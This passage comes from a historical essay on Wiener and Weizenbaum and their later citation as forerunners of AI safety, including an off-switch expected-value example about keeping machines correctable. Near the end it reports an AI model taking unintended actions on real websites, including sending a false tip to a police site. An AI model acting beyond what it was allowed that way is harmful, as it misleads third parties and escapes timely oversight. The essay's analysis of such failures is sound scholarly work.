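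Wiener supported this with an estimate of size. A neuron took up about a millionth of a cubic millimeter, and the smallest transistor took up about one cubic millimeter. If each neuron needed one transistor, a computer equal to the brain would fill a sphere some thirty feet across, and in practice it would fill a large office building. He found it hard to believe that the brain gained no advantage from having so much more machinery than existing computers.

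Neither ground has lasted, since a single chip now holds tens of billions of transistors, and language models write poems and work from vague instructions. Wiener partly allowed for this. In the 1960 article he placed learning machines one level above machines with a fixed policy, and he saw no foreseeable limit to the levels machines might reach. He thought the brain would be better at some level "for a long time at least", but that this level "may shift upwards and upwards". Anyone who reserves tasks for people because people do them better must therefore expect the list to shrink.

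Wiener gave one reason for leaving decisions to people that did not depend on what machines can do. He wrote that any sensible person would treat human purposes as paramount in the relation between people and machines. This led him to a more useful test than his rule about rendering to man and computer what belongs to each. A machine can learn a task on its own if there is an objective criterion of success, as in checkers. If only people can judge whether the result is good, a person has to stay in the system as a critic.

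His main example was translation. He described a check in which one machine translates an English text into Danish and another translates it back, so that a reader of English can see whether the meaning has survived. Passing this check was necessary but not sufficient, and he did not expect linguists to find formal rules that would do better. He proposed that an expert translator should teach the machine by correcting it. The machine could also offer several versions of each sentence and leave the choice to the expert. It might eventually learn enough to work without the expert, apart from an occasional refresher course.

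Wiener was stricter about medicine. He thought a machine could pick out facts for a doctor to use, but saw no need for it to complete the diagnosis alone. He expected a permanent policy of letting it do so to cause many deaths. He added that people would have to reconsider the division of work "again and again" as knowledge and circumstances changed.

Wiener came closest to saying that people should never delegate a decision to a machine when he wrote about life and death. At a dinner, some doctors had told him that medicine might one day postpone old age indefinitely. He reasoned that humanity could not survive if everyone lived on, so doctors would have to decide when to stop prolonging life for almost every patient. He doubted that people could trust a machine with such decisions if they had to ask it the right questions in advance without fully understanding how it would answer them.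 He had similar doubts about nuclear war, in which nobody was an expert because nobody had fought a war with atomic weapons on both sides. In both cases he objected to the conditions under which the machine would decide, but he did not say that a machine must never decide.

Wiener therefore did not rule out delegating any decision in principle. He wanted people to state their purpose correctly and keep a chance to intervene, and he believed this would take more thought than doing the work themselves. People doing a task themselves normally look a few steps ahead and adjust as difficulties arise, whereas the designer of an automatic system has to foresee every step.

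Two hypothetical cases show how the men differ. Suppose a program proposes criminal sentences that are as fair as any judge's, and a judge has a week to review each one. This would meet Wiener's conditions, but Weizenbaum would still object. Now suppose a program controls a power grid faster than its operators can follow. Wiener would consider this clearly dangerous, but Weizenbaum's argument from alien experience would not apply, because running a grid requires no understanding of grief or mercy.

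### The reviews of 1976

In his review, McCarthy reduced the book to five points, which Weizenbaum listed in his reply. The first was that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as people, and Weizenbaum could quote passages from his book that contradicted it. He accepted the second, that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do. He denied saying that science leads to a wrong view of life. He had said that any system of thought gives an impoverished view when people take it for the only legitimate one. McCarthy also linked the book to New Left politics and to a struggle over appointments at MIT, but neither charge affects whether the book's argument is sound.

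McCarthy made a better objection in a short review for *Physics Today* in January 1977. By then he acknowledged that Weizenbaum set no limit on the problems computers could solve, except those that required understanding people. He asked readers to imagine the 1976 presidential candidates debating whether programs should practice psychiatry when no program could. Once such questions became concrete, he wrote, people should discuss them in terms of costs and benefits rather than "obscenity", a word Weizenbaum had used for some experiments.

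The complaint that the warnings came too early no longer applies to Weizenbaum, since people now use programs for therapy. It would have counted against Wiener too, who wrote about machines starting nuclear wars at a time when the best learning machine played checkers. Wiener would have replied that scientists must imagine consequences before they arrive. Weizenbaum objected that computer therapy would spread an image of humanity that was "prohibitively costly to human culture", but he did not try to show how large this harm would be.

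Elsewhere in the book Weizenbaum declined to argue. Some biologists had proposed a pause in certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and he asked why they felt they had to give a reason. Buchanan answered that the public and its representatives cannot make informed decisions unless scientists explain theirs. Weizenbaum also told scientists to follow an inner voice, and Buchanan remarked that nobody is safer for knowing that someone else has consulted his conscience. Lederberg found it hard to discuss policy with someone who rejected instrumental reason in human affairs. These objections are right about how Weizenbaum defended some of his limits. They do not apply to his argument from alien experience, which gives a reason, or to Wiener, who always argued about purposes and how to achieve them.

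Weizenbaum wanted scientists to renounce projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". Buchanan objected that this would rule out almost any research worth applying. The objection also applies to Wiener, who asked people to be sure of a machine's purpose if they could not interrupt it, because nobody can be entirely sure. Wiener also warned that fail-safe devices, such as a pump designed to empty itself instead of exploding, are of little use against a danger nobody has recognized. But a scientist who accepts Weizenbaum's rule has to give up the project, while Wiener's demand for certainty applies only when people cannot step in, so an engineer can meet it by slowing the machine down or adding a way to stop it.

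Buchanan preferred Wiener's division of tasks, which he called much more constructive. He proposed that a program becomes less dangerous, whoever uses it, if it can show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. A manager could then learn enough to accept responsibility for its output. If the explanation is accurate, this would remedy the problem of systems that nobody understands, which Weizenbaum had described in 1972. Accuracy is hard to ensure with language models, which can write out reasoning that differs from the process that produced the answer.

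Even an accurate explanation of a program's decision would not fully answer Weizenbaum's objections in his 1976 book. A prisoner could read every step of the program's reasoning and still object to being sentenced by something that cannot go to prison. But the explanation would let him and the court see the basis of the decision and judge whether to accept it, a possibility Weizenbaum had ruled out in advance. For Wiener, an explanation would help only if it reached the operator in time to intervene.

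## How the two came to be cited as forerunners of AI safety

AI safety, meaning research and policy to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, became a field only in the twenty-first century. Before that, people who cited Wiener and Weizenbaum together were mostly interested in the duties of those who build and use computers. Writers on AI safety later began citing Wiener for one sentence in his 1960 article. Weizenbaum's place in the AI safety literature is much less secure.

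### Rosenberg's thesis and the Wiener Award

*Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), an early work that draws on both men, is a master's thesis that Ronni Rosenberg wrote at MIT under Weizenbaum's supervision. She argued that the less people understand a computer system, the more they have to trust it. In 1972 Weizenbaum had written as if a program were either understood or not, but Rosenberg said that understanding depends on the person and the task. An airline reservation system, for example, may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

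Like Weizenbaum, she worried less about programs based on a theory. Her example was MACSYMA, a very large program for solving calculus problems. She added that users may learn from the theory that an answer is wrong without learning how to repair the program.

Rosenberg used Wiener to explain why people trust machines and Weizenbaum to explain what follows from that trust. She quoted Wiener's passage on the gadget worshiper, who hopes to pass responsibility for a dangerous decision to a machine, and Weizenbaum's claim that responsibility had evaporated. Between the two, she described ordinary pressures to rely on computers. A company gains status by computerizing, and an employee who suggests checking the computer looks old-fashioned. Checking is also expensive. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, had written that a well-paid man could not afford to spend a week doing by hand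 what a computer does in five minutes. Rosenberg answered that in military command, the harm from unjustified dependence on a computer outweighs the expense of checking it.

She also came close to Wiener's problem of purpose, though she did not quote the 1960 article on it. Designers translate a problem into a form that a computer can handle, and they leave out whatever they cannot express in that form. The finished system may then treat only the symptoms that were easy to program, while its users believe it is solving the original problem. Proving that a program meets its specification does not catch this omission, because it happened before anyone wrote the specification.

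The thesis is stronger on definitions than on evidence. For example, Rosenberg cited only "hearsay" for her report that an executive at the computer company Burroughs considered incomprehensibility the industry's most serious problem.

In 1988 Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) gave Weizenbaum its Norbert Wiener Award. The group began in Palo Alto in 1981 to question the computerization of war, as Schuler (2013) recalled when announcing its dissolution. The first winner, in 1987, was David Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned from a government panel on missile defense. IEEE SSIT, the engineering society that took over the award, describes Wiener as a leader in assessing the social implications of new technology. ISOC's 1998 announcement, *IETF Wins Norbert Wiener Award*, likewise refers to public awareness of technology's "social and political consequences". Many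 of the later winners worked on privacy, free software or internet standards.

The award therefore links the two men as examples of professional conscience and has little to do with AI. Weizenbaum had spoken of computer specialists in similar terms in 1965. INSEIT's *Weizenbaum Award* also honors him for helping to found computer ethics in the 1970s.

### Wiener's sentence about purpose

When AI safety researchers quote Wiener, it is mostly his warning that people should be sure of a machine's purpose if they cannot interrupt it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley opened *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) with it and called it one of the earliest explanations of what goes wrong when a powerful autonomous system has an incorrect objective. Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, quoted it again in *Human Compatible* (2019), where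 he told how Samuel's checkers program had prompted Wiener's article. Brian Christian also quotes it in *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a history of the field for general readers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shortened Wiener's sentence, keeping his condition that people cannot interfere effectively but cutting his reason, that the machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to get the data in time. In 1972 Weizenbaum had done roughly the opposite, quoting Wiener on criticism that comes too late but leaving out what he said about purpose. Readers who know Wiener's article only from such extracts will see one half of the argument or the other.

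Russell also changed Wiener's remedy, which was to be quite sure of the purpose given to a machine. Russell thinks people will always leave something out, so he wants designers to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. In the 2016 paper, a person and a robot play a game in which both score according to the person's preferences. Only the person knows these preferences, so the robot does best by watching the person to learn them.

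A later paper by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), applies the idea to switching a machine off. A small example with invented figures shows the reasoning. Suppose a machine assigns a 60 percent chance that a plan will gain its owner 10 points and a 40 percent chance that it will cost him 20. Carrying out the plan without asking has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

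and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine lets the owner stop the plan, and he does so whenever it would hurt him, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A machine that scores by the owner's interests, and is unsure what they are, therefore does best to leave the switch in his hands.

This works only if he can use the switch in time, which is the part of Wiener's sentence that the 2016 paper cut. Suppose he stops a bad plan in time on a fraction q of occasions. The value is then

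6 − 8 × (1 − q)

which is 0 when he succeeds one time in four, and −2 when he never does. At that point his switch is worth nothing.

People discussing AI risk online have drawn on more of Wiener's article than the sentence about purpose. They also cite the war game won on points, the sorcerer's apprentice, the remark that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and the passage on automatic programming, which is the closest to Weizenbaum's thinking.

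The 2016 paper does not mention Weizenbaum, who had little to say about specifying goals. Researchers who study how people respond to chatbots do cite him. They use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a program with understanding it lacks.

### Weizenbaum in the anniversary year

*Joseph Weizenbaum* (2008), an obituary in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, described both ELIZA and his warning against giving machines responsibility for "genuinely human choices". Interest in him grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Berry used the 1976 book to examine ChatGPT, and The Guardian's *‘A certain danger lurks there’* (2023) described how the inventor of the first chatbot had turned against AI.

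In 2026, ELIZA turned sixty and *Computer Power and Human Reason* turned fifty. The celebrations centered on the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, a publicly founded research institute that opened in 2017 to study digitalization. The institute's *About Joseph Weizenbaum* explains that it chose the name because he criticized unreflective faith in technology. Its anniversary text says the 1976 book is about whether, and how far, people should leave decisions to machines.

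The Weizenbaum Institute's journal planned a special issue on ELIZA. The call for papers, *Special Issue* (2025), suggested topics such as the tendency to treat AI as human, the myths around it, and its commercial uses. The historian W. Patrick McCray also lectured at the institute in November 2026 on Weizenbaum and "the Myth of 'Thinking Machines'". These topics concern how people see and sell AI rather than the loss of control over a capable system.

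*Inventing ELIZA* (2026), a new history by eight authors, draws on archives at MIT, Stanford and UCLA and prints the program's original source code, according to Killscreen's *James Gleick Reviews Inventing ELIZA in the New York Review* (2026). Three of the eight, Berry, Ciston and Marino (2025), say the book shows that ELIZA was a sophisticated platform with several scripts, and that the simple therapist of popular memory was only one of them. They add that building ELIZA inspired Weizenbaum's later criticism of AI.

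Weizenbaum's warnings at the RAND symposium came in 1965, the year before he published ELIZA. This corrects the popular story that he became a critic out of shock at seeing people confide in the program. Uenuma (2026), in *Smithsonian* magazine, stresses his discovery that ELIZA could "induce powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. Such reactions may have strengthened his views, but they cannot have been their only source.

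Reviewers of the book used it to discuss the chatbots of 2026. Gleick (2026), in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, begins with the biologist Richard Dawkins, who talked with Anthropic's Claude for hours, renamed it Claudia and declared it conscious. Gleick treats this as a case of the ELIZA effect. He also takes up the book's question of how much ability people should give machines to influence their users, and says companies no longer ask it because influencing users is profitable.

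The *Los Angeles Times* columnist Michael Hiltzik wrote about Weizenbaum on 19 November. MIT News' summary, *The very first AI chatbot was released in 1966*, mentions Weizenbaum's warning against delegating important decisions to machines and says the column discusses a new book by Janet H. Murray. That book is probably *Inventing ELIZA*, for which Murray wrote the foreword. Hiltzik himself focuses on the companies, and thinks Weizenbaum's alarm matters more now because the "technological elite" has much more power than it did in Weizenbaum's day.

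Most writers cite Wiener for goals and the loss of control, and Weizenbaum for chatbots and delegation. Rosenberg instead cited Wiener on responsibility and Weizenbaum on systems that nobody understands. The anniversary events of 2026 largely passed over Weizenbaum's work on such systems, although it is the part of his work closest to current technical research. Interpretability researchers try to find out how a trained model arrives at its outputs, because its builders do not know. Weizenbaum described the same ignorance in 1972, though it had a different cause.

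### Objections to the label

Weizenbaum counted himself among social critics. Early in his 1976 book, he names several, including Arendt and the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, and thanks Lewis Mumford, a historian of cities and technology, for reading the whole manuscript. Mumford thought that modern societies had become a "Megamachine", a vast organization whose parts were people. He worried less about any particular device than about the belief that technology would solve every human problem.

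Weizenbaum wrote to Mumford for more than a decade. In March 1976 he reported that McCarthy had accused him of learning his writing style from Mumford, and was puzzled when this pleased him. A month later he described defending Mumford at a conference where the historian Melvin Kranzberg had attacked the "enemies of technology". By 1978 he was telling Mumford that the world was getting worse exponentially while his own efforts grew only linearly.

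Calling Weizenbaum a forerunner of AI safety leaves out much of what he cared about. Safety researchers usually ask how to make a system do what people want, while he and Mumford asked why a society wanted the system and how it affected people's idea of themselves. In 1977 Weizenbaum wrote in the *Baltimore Sun* that people who act like computers might be more frightening than computers that pretend to be people.

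The same objection would apply to Wiener, who called corporations and armies machines of flesh and blood and is still cited in the AI safety literature. Weizenbaum's account of incomprehensible programs concerns how large teams write software. It does not depend on Mumford, and an engineer can accept it while rejecting everything Weizenbaum said about modern society.

Other critics who draw on Weizenbaum reject the project of AI altogether. Suchman (2026), in *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, returns to ELIZA and argues that the important differences between people and machines have persisted through every change of technique. She holds that digital input cannot capture people's ability to work out together what they mean as a situation unfolds in a world they share. She aims to show the limits of computers without belittling what they can do, and to draw attention to the people and economic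 interests responsible for their consequences.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from the start. McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label for a mixed list of research topics when they applied for money in 1955, and they also wanted some distance from Wiener's cybernetics. McCarthy later wrote that he had wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him. AI safety researchers have thus adopted Wiener as a forerunner even though the founders of AI tried to keep him at a distance.

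Weizenbaum would have been an uncertain ally for these critics. He shared their dislike of the field's claims, but he saw no bound on how intelligent a computer could become, and the limits he proposed were about what people ought to do. Despite her title, Suchman's argument is closer to Weizenbaum's point that a machine's experience will always be alien than to a claim about performance, since millions of people now hold long and useful conversations with computers.

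Bender is right that a program that predicts protein shapes and a chatbot have little in common, and they need different precautions. This criticism doesn't weaken Wiener's warning, which never depended on the word "intelligence" and applies to any machine that pursues a goal faster than people can correct it.

The Pessimists Archive, a project that collects past alarms about new technology, presents Wiener as an early AI alarmist, and a reader may conclude that today's warnings will fare no better than his. The mass unemployment he predicted did not occur in the following decades, which is a good reason to distrust his forecasts. His 1960 argument is different because it concerns what people must do if they cannot interrupt a machine, and doesn't predict when that will happen.

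### Two events of 2026

Neither man could have had language models in mind, so recent events give an independent test of their arguments. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Fortune described one of them that month in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

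Wiener had warned that human criticism may arrive long after a machine has finished its task, as it did here. He expected people to fall behind because they could not follow the machine's operation quickly enough. But a false tip on a web form is easy to understand once somebody reads it. The case suggests that criticism can also come late because nobody is looking, a problem that Wiener's article does not discuss and that a faster or cleverer operator would not have solved.

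The delay did little damage because the police could discard the tip. If detectives had acted on it, they might have questioned an innocent person long before anyone at Anthropic noticed. The company responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This fits Wiener's reasoning well, because Anthropic could not be sure what the model would do and so removed the model's chance to do something irrevocable.

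The other event is far more serious. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the American military used Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that press accounts citing US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to a report in The Next Web that month.

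In 1972 Weizenbaum wrote that no human being any longer answered for a machine's output, and he named the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate shows why requiring a human to make the final decision achieves little unless that person also has time to question the recommendation. It does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people can review targets at the same time and planners may have chosen some well in advance.

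Two of the reported causes involve human failures. If the intelligence was outdated, somebody had failed to update it, and if there were warnings, somebody received them and went ahead. An inquiry can trace such failures, so responsibility has not literally evaporated. Yet by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings. The reason could be secrecy as easily as an incomprehensible system, since the investigators may know exactly what happened. The case would support Weizenbaum's argument only if people with full access to the records and the software could not explain why the school was on the list.
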